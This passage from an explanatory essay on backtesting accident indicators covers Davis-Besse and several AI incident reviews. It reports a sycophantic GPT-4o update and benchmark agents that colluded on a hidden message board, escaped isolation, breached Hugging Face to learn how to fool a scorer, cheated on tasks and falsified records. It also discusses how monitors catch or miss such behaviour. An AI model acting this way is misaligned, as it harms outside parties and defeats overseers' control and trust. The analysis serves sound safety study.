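A company that blinds its raters should check that the blinding worked, which it can do by asking them at the end to guess which periods came before incidents. If they do much better than the indicator's readings would allow, something in the files revealed the answer, such as a customer's name or an unusually thick folder. In a small company some raters will recognise the incident, and the company may have to bring in outside raters.

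Blinding the raters also protects only the ratings from hindsight bias. If the tester chose to count out-of-scope actions because those actions preceded the known incidents, hindsight still shaped the choice of indicator, even if the raters count fairly.

### Sham accident dates

To test the whole search for an indicator, the tester picks sham dates on which nothing happened, treats them as incidents, and repeats every step that led to the chosen indicator.

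Suppose the company has three incidents, tried 50 indicators under the four-week rule, and found one that fired before all three. The tester can have a computer draw three random dates from quiet periods, check whether any of the 50 indicators fired before all three, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the indicators behave like the useless ones in the table, about 870 of the 1,000 runs will produce a perfect record, and the result for the real dates is no evidence that the indicator works. If only 10 runs do, chance is an unlikely explanation for the real result. Because every run uses the same 50 indicators, the method also accounts for their tendency to fire together, which the formula ignores.

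The company can run the same test on an investigator by providing the records up to an ordinary day, falsely saying that an agent wiped a customer's data that day, and asking for the warning signs. If the list looks as convincing as the one for a real incident, the real list deserves little weight. Fischhoff's results suggest that the two lists would often look equally convincing, since false endings, like true ones, shifted his students' judgments.

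Sham dates have to resemble the real ones. If incidents cluster in busy weeks and the tester draws the sham dates from all weeks, an indicator that merely tracks workload will pass. The files must also stop at the sham or real date, because the records of a real incident keep growing afterwards. The exercise with investigators misleads colleagues, who may not take part in good faith a second time, so the company should tell them beforehand that some of the dates are false.

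### Held-out incidents

The most direct check on overfitting is to set the threshold on some incidents and test it on others. When the fictional company compared 12 incidents with quiet weeks, the indicator had fired before 9 of the incidents, a hit rate of 75%. That figure combines the eight earliest incidents, which the tester had used to set the threshold, with the last four, which the tester had kept aside.

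| | Rate before each incident, per 10,000 sessions | Fired at a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight earlier incidents | 2.6, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 6.0, 6.8, 7.5, 9.3 | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Four held-out incidents | 3.9, 4.7, 5.9, 8.1 | 2 of 4 (50%) |

A threshold of 5 fits the earlier incidents closely, with three of their readings only just above it, but it fits the new incidents less well. The hit rate to report is the one for the new incidents, 2 out of 4, although with so few events its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 93%.

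The drop from 88% to 50% may reflect overfitting, but it could also be due to chance or a change in the kind of incident. If the true hit rate were the same for both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time. Seven of the eight earlier incidents were clear cases of an agent exceeding its scope, compared with one of the four held-out incidents. Whichever explanation is right, 75% is probably too high an estimate of the hit rate for the next incident.

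The indicator still has some value, because one that fired at random in 10% of weeks would catch two or more of four incidents only about 5% of the time. But the tester should also work out the false-alarm rate on later quiet weeks. If it has risen to 20% since the threshold was set, the chance of catching two or more at random is 18%, and the result is much weaker evidence that the indicator works.

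The held-out incidents should be the latest ones, not a random selection. Two incidents in the same month may have the same cause, and a random split could put one in each group, so the indicator would be tested on a near copy of an incident already used to fit it. Splitting by date also matches how the company will use the indicator, on later incidents.

A held-out incident can be used for only one test. If the tester sees the result, lowers the threshold to 4.5 to catch the reading of 4.7, and reports that the indicator caught 3 out of 4, all 12 incidents have shaped the indicator and none is left to test it. Bailey and colleagues make the related point that, in finance, a held-out test does not account for how many versions the researcher tried. Holding incidents out also does not hide them from people who already know about them. A designer who worked at the company through all 12 may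 choose a metric that suits the last four without looking at their readings, which is one reason to register predictions before an indicator goes into use.

### Too few accidents, and too different

Many safety engineers would object that these methods are designed for fields with plenty of data. A company with three accidents can't spare one for testing, and if the three had different causes, holding one out doesn't test indicators fitted to the other two.

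The first part of the objection is right about what the company can prove, but having few incidents makes the precautions more necessary. In the table of useless indicators, the chance of a spurious perfect record under the four-week rule is 3% with seven incidents and 87% with three. A plan and sham dates take time but use up none of the company's accident data.

Some companies can add data from precursors that involve the same failure. A company can also rotate the held-out event. If it has 12 incidents, it sets the threshold on 11, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each incident has been left out once. This gives 12 tests without setting aside a third of the data. It reveals a threshold that fits the incidents too closely, but not a metric that someone chose because it suited all 12.

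The differences between accidents are harder to deal with. If each accident has its own mechanism, there is no particular reason to expect an indicator that fits past accidents to catch the next one, and the problem is testing on the past at all. A held-out test at least gives some measure of how much accidents differ. The company's indicator missed two held-out incidents, both less clear cases. The company might conclude that its count of out-of-scope actions works for one kind of incident, and that this kind is becoming less common.

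If there has been only one accident, none can be held out to test the indicator. The case for the indicator then has to rest on engineering, as with the foam strikes before Columbia, and the company should describe the indicator as untested.

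## Davis-Besse, where the official indicators gave no warning

An accident is a better test of an indicator if the designer did not know about it. In January 1999 NRC staff proposed a set of indicators for nuclear plants, with thresholds for each. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where staff had misread a stuck valve in 1977, found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC could not have fitted its indicators to a cavity that nobody had found. The indicators gave no warning of the cavity, although other quantities at the plant had changed, some of them nearly three years before the discovery.

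### How the NRC tested its indicators

The NRC had judged plants largely by inspection, and its staff conceded that the results were too subjective. Travers (1999), in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, proposed twenty indicators covering seven areas, including events that upset the reactor, safety equipment, and the barriers that hold in radioactive material. Each reading would be green, white, yellow or red, though some indicators had no red or yellow threshold. Up to three unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours of operation, or about a year, would be green, and more than 25 would be red. A white reading could lead to extra inspections. The NRC (2000) planned to start using the indicators at every operating plant on 2 April 2000.

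The staff checked the indicators against several plants that the agency had already classed as poor, declining, average or superior. The indicators generally distinguished poor plants from superior ones, but they were less effective for plants in between. Some plants had been rated poor because of design faults or other problems that no indicator measured. The staff also compared the indicators with events from the precursor program, and expected "limited leading indication" for many of those events.

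The comparison with rated plants tested whether the indicators agreed with the NRC's opinion, not whether they changed before accidents. It was also an easy test, because the indicators only had to separate the best plants from the worst. For Davis-Besse, the NRC's opinion was wrong. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative agency of the US Congress, the NRC consistently rated the plant's operator a "good performer" while the corrosion was probably under way. If the staff had included Davis-Besse among the good plants, green readings there would have counted as evidence that the indicators worked.

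The staff judged that accidents caused by a failed barrier, such as a break that lets out the reactor's cooling water, were too rare and potentially too dangerous to monitor with an indicator, so inspectors would check the barriers instead. The staff also proposed no separate measure of safety culture, because it assumed that a poor culture would eventually push some indicator past its threshold or show up in an inspection.

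The vessel lid is one of these barriers, so the plan relied on inspectors to notice it corroding. But GAO found that the operator's good rating had led to fewer inspections and fewer questions about the plant.

### The cavity in the lid

The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid, most of them for the machinery that moves the control rods. Water that leaks from a cracked nozzle turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. Dry acid does little harm, but a hot, wet solution of it can dissolve several inches of steel a year.

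In *Confirmatory Action Letter Response*, Bergendahl (2002) sent the NRC the root-cause report of FirstEnergy, which operated the plant. Its investigators estimated that a crack started in nozzle 3 around 1990 and broke through the nozzle wall between 1994 and 1996. Corrosion sped up from about 1998. By 2002 the cavity was about 8 inches long and went through more than 6 inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about 0.3 inches thick still held back the water, and it was not designed to withstand the reactor's pressure.

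Workers found the cavity during a repair, when the nozzle tipped sideways as they withdrew a machine. If the lining had given way, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

### Why the leak indicator stayed quiet

Of the twenty indicators, the rate at which the reactor lost cooling water was the most closely related to the problem. This indicator would turn white above 50% of the limit in the plant's licence and yellow above 100%. Davis-Besse's limit for unidentified leakage, meaning water lost with no known source, was 1 gallon per minute.

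If the indicator used that limit, it would have turned white only if the plant lost more than 0.5 gallons per minute. FirstEnergy's investigators estimated that the nozzles leaked no more than 0.15 to 0.20 gallons per minute, even in the last months. If the indicator covered only leaks with a known source, the nozzle leak could not have affected it, because nobody had found the leak.

A lower threshold would not have given an early warning either. The measured rate varied from day to day by 0.05 to 0.1 gallons per minute, thousands of times more than the typical nozzle leak at other plants, which was around 0.00001 gallons per minute or less. A leak that small would still leave a visible deposit on a clean lid within two years. Bergendahl calls the leak rate "at best a late-term indicator" of leaking nozzles.

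A backtest that counted any threshold crossing in the three years before the discovery would have wrongly credited the indicator with a warning. In April 1999, before the program began, unidentified leakage reached about 0.8 gallons per minute, above the threshold of 0.5. That water was coming from safety valves elsewhere in the system, and the leakage fell after workers serviced them.

### The assumption nobody tracked

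In 1993, the NRC and the industry considered this kind of accident but thought it unlikely. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) explains that they expected staff to find a leaking nozzle, by looking for acid deposits, before the lid corroded badly. This assumption holds only if staff can see where every nozzle meets the lid and the lid is clean enough for a new deposit to stand out.

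Neither was true at Davis-Besse. Staff looked at the lid through small openings near its edge, using a camera on a pole that could not reach the centre, where the leaking nozzles were. Several plants of the same design had begun cutting larger openings in the early 1990s, but Davis-Besse never did, despite proposals over several years. In 1998 the camera angle may have led inspectors to believe they had seen the top of the lid when they were one or two nozzles away from it. In 2000 staff ran out of time to clean the lid and left some of the acid on it, without a written evaluation of whether that was safe.

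The plant could have tracked the share of its 69 nozzles that staff had seen on clean metal at each refuelling. This figure would have been below 100% in 1996, 1998 and 2000. It would have shown that the inspections did not support the claim based on them, but not that the lid was corroding. A plant with sound nozzles and equally incomplete inspections would have triggered the same warning. The NRC task force found that the agency had accepted key industry assumptions without independent checks, including assumptions about how well plants carried out their acid inspections.

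The task force also found that wet acid could corrode steel by about 4 inches a year at leak rates too small to measure. Some people at the NRC knew of the tests that showed this, but most of the staff did not.

### The signals that did move

FirstEnergy's report has a chapter on possible lead indicators. Two of them come from equipment that draws in air from the containment building around the reactor. Air coolers blow the air over cold, damp fins, where airborne acid sticks. Radiation monitors draw it through filters, which the acid clogs. Leakage in the table is in gallons per minute (gpm).

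| Signal | How it changed | Explanation at the time | When it also occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning of air coolers | 17 cleanings from November 1998 to May 1999, 2 in June and July 1999, 9 from June 2000 to May 2001, then none | Leaking safety valves, later leaking flanges | 1992, because of a flange leak |
| Clogged monitor filters | Changed about monthly at first, every 1 to 3 weeks from May 1999, every other day by November 2001 | The same | 1992, because of a flange leak |
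| Iron oxide on the filters | Found by a laboratory in samples from May 1999 | None that accounted for it | No comparison available |
| Unidentified leakage | Average 0.05 gpm between the 1996 and 1998 refuellings, 0.15 to 0.25 after May 1999, and a further rise of 0.10 to 0.15 from October 2001 | Leaking valves and flanges | Up to 0.4 gpm in the early 1990s, with many leaking flanges |
| Acid on the lid | Mostly thin and white in 1996, rusty clumps in 1998, hard red deposits in 2000, about 900 pounds in 2002 | Leaking flanges | Reddish deposits here in 1993; over 500 pounds at Turkey Point 4 in Florida, with minor corrosion |

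The explanations for the clogged coolers were reasonable at first. In October 1998, to solve a piping problem, the plant deliberately broke two discs that would have contained any leakage from the safety valves. The coolers began to clog within weeks, and staff blamed the valves. They fixed the piping in May 1999, but the coolers needed cleaning again in June and July, and the acid removed in July was rust-coloured.

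Staff then suspected the flanges, the bolted joints above the lid, which had leaked on and off for years. They repaired five of them in 2000. However, earlier flange leaks had never made the coolers need cleaning, which was evidence against this explanation.

The two signals from the air also need a comparison with other plants, since coolers and filters might clog anywhere. In its account of them, FirstEnergy compared Davis-Besse only with its own past. Estimating a false-alarm rate would require the cleaning and filter logs of similar plants for the same years. The comparison for nozzle leaks is better. Leaks at six other plants of the same design stayed small, and deposits from leaks like these were typically less than a cubic inch of acid, so a leaking nozzle alone did not mean there was a cavity.

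### Which signals survive the hindsight checks

FirstEnergy's investigators knew about the cavity when they chose these signals. They also examined three kinds of radiation readings and ventilation fan failures, but found that none pointed clearly to the nozzles. The table therefore shows the more promising of the signals they examined.

The test must leave out evidence that did not exist at the time. Staff learned only in 2002 that the flange repairs of 2000 had worked, so until then a leaking flange was a possible cause. The estimate of 900 pounds of acid comes from video taken in 2002. The estimated date when the crack broke through comes from the later investigation, although it is useful for choosing quiet periods.

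Testing a false accident date shows how much of the remaining list could come from ordinary leaks. Suppose an investigator in 1992 had been wrongly told that acid had just eaten through the lid. The investigator would have found clogged filters, fouled coolers, a record of 21 leaking flanges, and a report from the 1991 refuelling of excessive acid on the lid, which had flowed out through the openings. That list is about as persuasive as the one from 2002, even though FirstEnergy estimated that no crack had yet broken through a nozzle in 1992.

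Unlike the later clogging, the 1992 clogging stopped when workers fixed the flange. A narrower signal would therefore be clogging that continues after staff have repaired the leak they blamed for it. This signal would have fired in June 1999, but it is ambiguous, because another ordinary leak could have replaced the first.

Judged as warnings of corrosion, the signals come out as follows:

- **Unidentified leakage** fails. It was higher in the early 1990s, when the lid was probably sound, than for most of the period when the lid was corroding.
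- **Cooler cleanings and clogged filters** survive only as evidence that coolant was leaking somewhere. The most intense spell of cleaning coincided with the valve leak, and the cleanings stopped nine months before the plant shut down, while the cavity was probably still growing.
- **Acid on the lid** is also weak by quantity. Its rusty colour is more relevant, but some of the deposits were reddish in 1993.
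- **Iron oxide on the filters** survives best. It came from a laboratory analysis done nearly three years before anyone knew the outcome, and it bears directly on the mechanism, because rust means that steel is corroding.

The ventilation fans were another possible source of iron. One failed in February 1999, and its blades had rubbed hard against the housing. But iron kept appearing after both fans had stopped, and the particles on the filters were unlike those the blades would have shed.

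Acting on the iron in May 1999 could have made a large difference. FirstEnergy's investigators estimated that the cavity had grown at an average of 2 inches a year for about four years. At a constant rate, it would have been about 2.4 inches long in May 1999. If growth had started at zero and sped up steadily, it would have been less than an inch long.

The evidence for iron as an indicator still comes from one event. Leaking acid can rust other steel parts without threatening the vessel, and a tester would have to analyse filters from other plants to learn how often that happens. On the evidence from Davis-Besse, iron on the filters justified a search for corroding steel, but staff could not have learned from it that the lid was the part at risk.

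### Who knew, and what they did

Most of these signals reached people who could have investigated them. As soon as the filters began to clog, plant staff took the clogging as a sign of a coolant leak, and they searched for the leak in 1999 and 2000. They also put four large air filters in the containment building for about two months, with no notable effect. Staff stopped searching after they found the leaking flanges, and nobody explained the iron.

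GAO found that NRC inspectors knew about the acid on the lid and the clogged monitors, but did not realise how serious they could be and did not fully pass the information on. NRC officials told GAO that the agency would have acted only if it had considered the signs a significant safety concern. An earlier or stronger warning would probably have led to the same response unless people had already agreed what it meant.

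Cracks at other plants did prompt the NRC to act. In spring 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles, which could make a nozzle break off. By the end of November, every other plant of Davis-Besse's design had found cracked nozzles. The NRC had asked plants at high risk to inspect by 31 December, and it began preparing an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but then let the plant run until 16 February 2002, partly on the basis of a risk estimate. GAO's consultants concluded that the estimate was too low and far too uncertain, and even so it exceeded the risk the NRC generally accepts.

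The nozzle cracks at other plants were good evidence that Davis-Besse had them too, and the inspection they prompted led to the discovery of the cavity. They gave little reason to expect a cavity, though, since none of those plants had one.

### What the NRC changed

The task force made 51 recommendations, and according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page, senior managers endorsed all but two. By 2004 the agency required plants to examine their vessel lids more thoroughly. It had also trained inspectors on cracking and boric acid and revised its guidance on how they follow up on problems at plants.

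GAO thought the NRC's response was not enough. More than half of the planned actions were still incomplete in March 2004. The NRC also had no plans to address three broader weaknesses in how it spots early signs of declining safety, decides whether to shut a plant down, and checks that plants carry out promised fixes. It rejected two of GAO's five recommendations, one for better ways to detect problems early and one for guidance on shutdown decisions.

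Not all outside critics had foreseen the problem. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a regular critic of the NRC, had praised the 1999 proposals to a Senate subcommittee as "comprehensive and thorough" (*Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists*). After the cavity was discovered, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), a campaign group, told the task force that weak oversight at Davis-Besse had seriously damaged public trust in the NRC (*Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service*, 2002).

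The dispute over early detection is hard to settle with evidence from one plant. The iron on the filters supports GAO, because it was an early sign and the plant had recorded it in writing. The NRC could fairly reply that the sign was specific to one mechanism, and that a general indicator built from it would have missed the next problem. Tracking the share of the lid that staff had actually seen avoids that difficulty, because it doesn't require predicting which nozzle will leak, and any plant that relies on such inspections could report it.

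## What reviews of AI incidents show about deployment metrics

AI companies have begun to publish post-incident reviews, in which the company or an outside investigator explains an incident, its causes and the signals that preceded it. Few are written as backtests, but a reader can use them that way by asking which metrics existed before the incident, which of them moved, which the company built afterwards, and whether anyone checked how the metrics behave when nothing goes wrong. Reviews of two incidents in 2025 and one in 2026 contain enough detail to try this.

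### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Staff could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

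OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed:

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who received the new version | Good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
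| Expert testers | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some said it felt "slightly off" |

None of OpenAI's release checks measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not made any of this part of its release process.

The A/B test was also weak because OpenAI judged the update partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating it had partly trained the update on. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, and a model that has learned to please raters will score well whether or not its answers are better. The nuclear precursor scores had a similar problem, because an indicator that counts days out of service will agree with a score calculated from those days.

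The testers' unease was the only warning sign. OpenAI weighed it against the good numbers, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. It now thinks the testers were "hinting at something important". That may be true, but the review does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the April update was one of them, there are four others to compare it with. If testers had had no doubts about any of those four, their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 60%, and the likelihood ratio as low as 1.7, even if they always noticed a bad update. If they had had doubts about two of the four, the ratio would probably be about 2.

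After the incident, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional trial phase for volunteers, and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. The people designing the new tests know which update went wrong, so flagging that update is only weak evidence that a test works. OpenAI could learn more by also running the tests on saved versions of the four earlier updates. If the tests flagged all four, either the tests are too sensitive or those versions were sycophantic too, and staff would have to read the answers to find out which.

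### Three faults in Claude that the evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made Claude, the model of the AI company Anthropic, give worse answers to some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates and, for the first fault, the size:

| Fault | Began | Who it affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | From 4 September |
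| Stray characters, such as Thai words in an English answer | 25 August | A small subset of users of three models | 2 September |
| A compiler error that sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | Users of Haiku 3.5, perhaps also of two other models | 4 and 12 September |

Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and its engineers tested changes by hand and released them to a small group first. It says that its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

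An average can easily hide a fault of this size. Suppose a healthy model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and a fault cuts this to 60% on affected requests. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance moves the result by about 1.3 points between runs. With 16% affected, the average falls by 3.2 points, and an attentive engineer might notice. Reducing this random variation to half of the 0.16-point drop would take about 250,000 questions. More questions would not help if the tests bypassed the faulty routing. Anthropic now plans to run its evaluations continuously on the live system to catch errors of that kind.

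User complaints did increase in early August, but staff found the increase hard to tell from normal variation. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints also spiked on 29 August, the day of a routine change that sent far more requests to the wrong servers, but nobody immediately connected the two. Anthropic does not publish the number of complaints, so outsiders cannot judge whether the early rise was a usable warning or normal variation.

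The choice of denominator matters here too. The first fault affected 16% of requests in its worst hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong server. If 1% of messages go astray independently, someone who sends 50 has about a 40% chance of at least one error. The errors clustered, however, because users who reached the wrong server tended to stay on it, so some people were affected much more than the average suggests. An indicator that counted affected users, or the longest run of bad answers, might have moved earlier than one that counted requests.

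The third fault also had a precursor. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they installed a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, and its removal exposed a deeper fault. A tester could use the December discovery as a reference event, since it has a date and a known mechanism.

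Of the two companies, Anthropic came closer to checking quiet periods. It built evaluations that can more reliably tell a working implementation from a broken one, which requires running them on both, but it does not report how often they wrongly fail a working version. Its privacy rules also limit what anyone could reconstruct, because engineers generally cannot read conversations that users have not reported. Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), helps with dates. An entry from the evening of 12 September reports that one fault also affected another model, and an entry ten minutes later announces fixes for every known cause. These entries show what the company knew at the time, which a review written afterwards can blur.

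### The signals before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

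The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 dates three occasions before the break-in when staff noticed something:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response | 46 |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
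| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of an internal service under the agents' traffic, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restored it with restrictions | 6 |

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board by the next day. Staff did not connect any of this with Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

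The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July neither its existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. The people who decided whether to resume testing lacked information that others in the company had, much as TWA did not know about United's near miss even though the FAA's tower at Dulles did.

The decision of 27 June may have looked reasonable at the time. Network scanning is expected during a hacking test, so the alert was probably weak evidence of anything worse. The message board was much stranger. OpenAI does not give its reasons for the decision, so outsiders cannot tell how staff weighed the two. Mowshowitz (2026) also criticises this omission in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so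 it does not explain the decision either.

OpenAI concluded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further in its headline than OpenAI did. An earlier response might have been another set of repairs like those of 5 July, which did not prevent the break-in.

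The list of signals also depends on when it was compiled. Küsters wrote *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* after OpenAI staff had described the events at a conference on 5 August but before the technical report appeared. He understood that the activity had come to light only through the crash, about two months after it began. A backtest based on that account would have left out the signals from May and June. The technical report can cause the opposite error. Its timeline begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the internal service, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI noticed the file at the time. An indicator that counted the file in April would have look-ahead bias.

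### What OpenAI measured afterwards

OpenAI then searched millions of recorded runs for misbehaviour, mostly by examining the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It looked closely at training runs that had contributed to the research model. As training went on in one of them, agents more often probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch. They also cheated on tasks more often, and in some cases training had rewarded the cheating. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but its more serious forms, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply.

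These trends look like warnings that OpenAI could have seen weeks before the break-in. There are two reasons for doubt.

The measurements come from a search that did not exist at the time. OpenAI writes that it had improved its ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident "with the benefit of hindsight", so the search is tuned to what the agents eventually did. If early misbehaviour took other forms, the search may have missed more of it than of later misbehaviour, which would make the rise look steeper than it was. A proper backtest would use whatever detector OpenAI had in May.

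OpenAI also reports no comparison with training runs for models that caused no incident. Probing might rise in every long training run as a model becomes more capable and more persistent. OpenAI found rare cases of improvised communication while training some of its other models, not only the research model. The published trends are not enough to calculate a false-alarm rate, and the technical report gives none for any of its measurements or monitors.

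METR's data have the same gap. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, and METR received about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for traces of the message board or the intrusion. Like the Challenger graph, this sample leaves out the uneventful cases, here the agents that never joined the board.

According to OpenAI's report, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and many of these were probably impossible. The 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). This association is much stronger than any likelihood ratio from the shuttle or airline records. It suggests using the number of agents working on never-solved tasks as an indicator, which would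 not require reading transcripts. But this indicator would be chosen with hindsight, and the risky condition it marks could last for months without any incident.

METR's data suggest that traffic in the service that hosted the message board is another simple candidate metric. The storage area contained about 20 million entries by 19 July. About 1.2 million belonged to the message board, and in an initial inspection less than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. If that is right, total traffic was at least twenty times the ordinary level. Messages on the main board began on 8 July, and more than 50 agents joined within hours, so a count of new entries might have jumped two or three days before the break-in. However, the count would not have been enough to identify the danger, and the number of entries by 11 July is unclear.

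The transcripts are imperfect evidence. METR estimates that over 7% of them contain records that the agents had deliberately falsified, all in small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it published its own. METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these readers missed a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and the readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They also knew what had happened, which a tester has to keep from graders.

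### Would today's monitors have caught it?

OpenAI also tested detectors on the recorded incident. One was the automatic reviewer it offers to customers of Codex, its programming tool. The reviewer is a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

The other was a new monitoring system that reads the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had monitored its internal programming agents this way, but not the tests in which the incident began. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article about an account the company published on 29 October 2026, reports that OpenAI replayed the incident through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging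 Face. The article adds that no independent validation has appeared.

Neither test could produce a false alarm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also describes a live case, which is more useful evidence. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI could not have tuned the system to this event in advance, but a single success leaves the hit rate very uncertain.

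Küsters doubts that monitors of this kind can work at scale, because they have to pick out a few dangerous runs among millions. Suppose a company's agents make a million runs a week, of which 10 are dangerous, and a monitor catches 9 of the 10 and fires on 0.1% of the others. Staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms and 9 real ones each week. To get one false alarm per real one, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. Küsters concludes that nobody has solved this problem. The September case shows that an alert can reach a person in time, but whether staff can keep responding so quickly depends on how many other alerts they receive.

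In this system, cheap detectors screen all the traffic, and more thorough and expensive reviewers examine what they flag. OpenAI also sends the reviewers a random 5% of the unflagged traffic. Testers should copy this step because it lets the company estimate how many dangerous runs the detectors miss without waiting for an accident. If the reviewers found three dangerous runs in that sample, the detectors would have missed about 60 in total.

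### A flat count can hide worse events

OpenAI's figures on communication between agents show that an overall rate can hide a rise in serious cases. The rate at which agents communicated without permission stayed almost level while the serious cases increased. OpenAI drew the serious cases on an expanded scale, which suggests that they were a small share of the total. If so, even a sharp rise in them would have added little to the overall rate.

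The fictional company could face the same problem. Suppose its agents take about 20 out-of-scope actions a week in 50,000 sessions, or 4 per 10,000, which is below the indicator's threshold of 5. At first, one action every two weeks is serious, such as an attempt to delete records. Later, three a week are serious, but the total is still 20. The indicator doesn't fire, even though serious actions have become six times as frequent.

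A separate count of serious actions would do better. An alarm set at three a week would go off falsely in about one week in 70 at the old rate and correctly in 58% of weeks at the new one. Because small counts vary by chance, the company would sometimes wait two or three weeks for the alarm, but that may still be far better than using an indicator that cannot detect the change.

The company has to set its severity scale before an incident happens. If its staff write the scale after agents have attacked someone by sharing stolen data, they will rank data sharing highest, and earlier events will seem to have been leading up to the attack. The nuclear precursor scores avoid part of this problem because analysts calculate them from a risk model. But the first version of those scores ranked a stuck relief valve at Davis-Besse 44th out of 52, so a scale fixed in advance can also misjudge severity.

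### An alarm that changes no decision

The alarm of 27 June fired two weeks before the break-in, and responders investigated it properly, but the test continued. Expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but it was still released. Both warnings would count as successes in a table of hits and misses.

A backtest should therefore record each firing and the decision that followed it. It can then report two hit rates, one for incidents before which the indicator fired and one for incidents before which somebody acted on it in a way that could have helped. The second is harder to judge. OpenAI's response on 5 July removed the weakness that agents had used, so on a strict reading somebody acted. Küsters argues that this kind of repair is no longer enough, and that the question is whether the system returns to the same state by another route. By that standard the response failed within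 three days.

OpenAI has since changed its rules for responding to alerts. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Challenger engineers faced the opposite burden of proof when NASA wanted them to show that a cold launch was unsafe. The rule would cause little disruption with one false page a month, but ten a day would give staff a strong incentive to find reasons for calling alerts false, and the company might end up in the same situation as in June.

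### What a review should record

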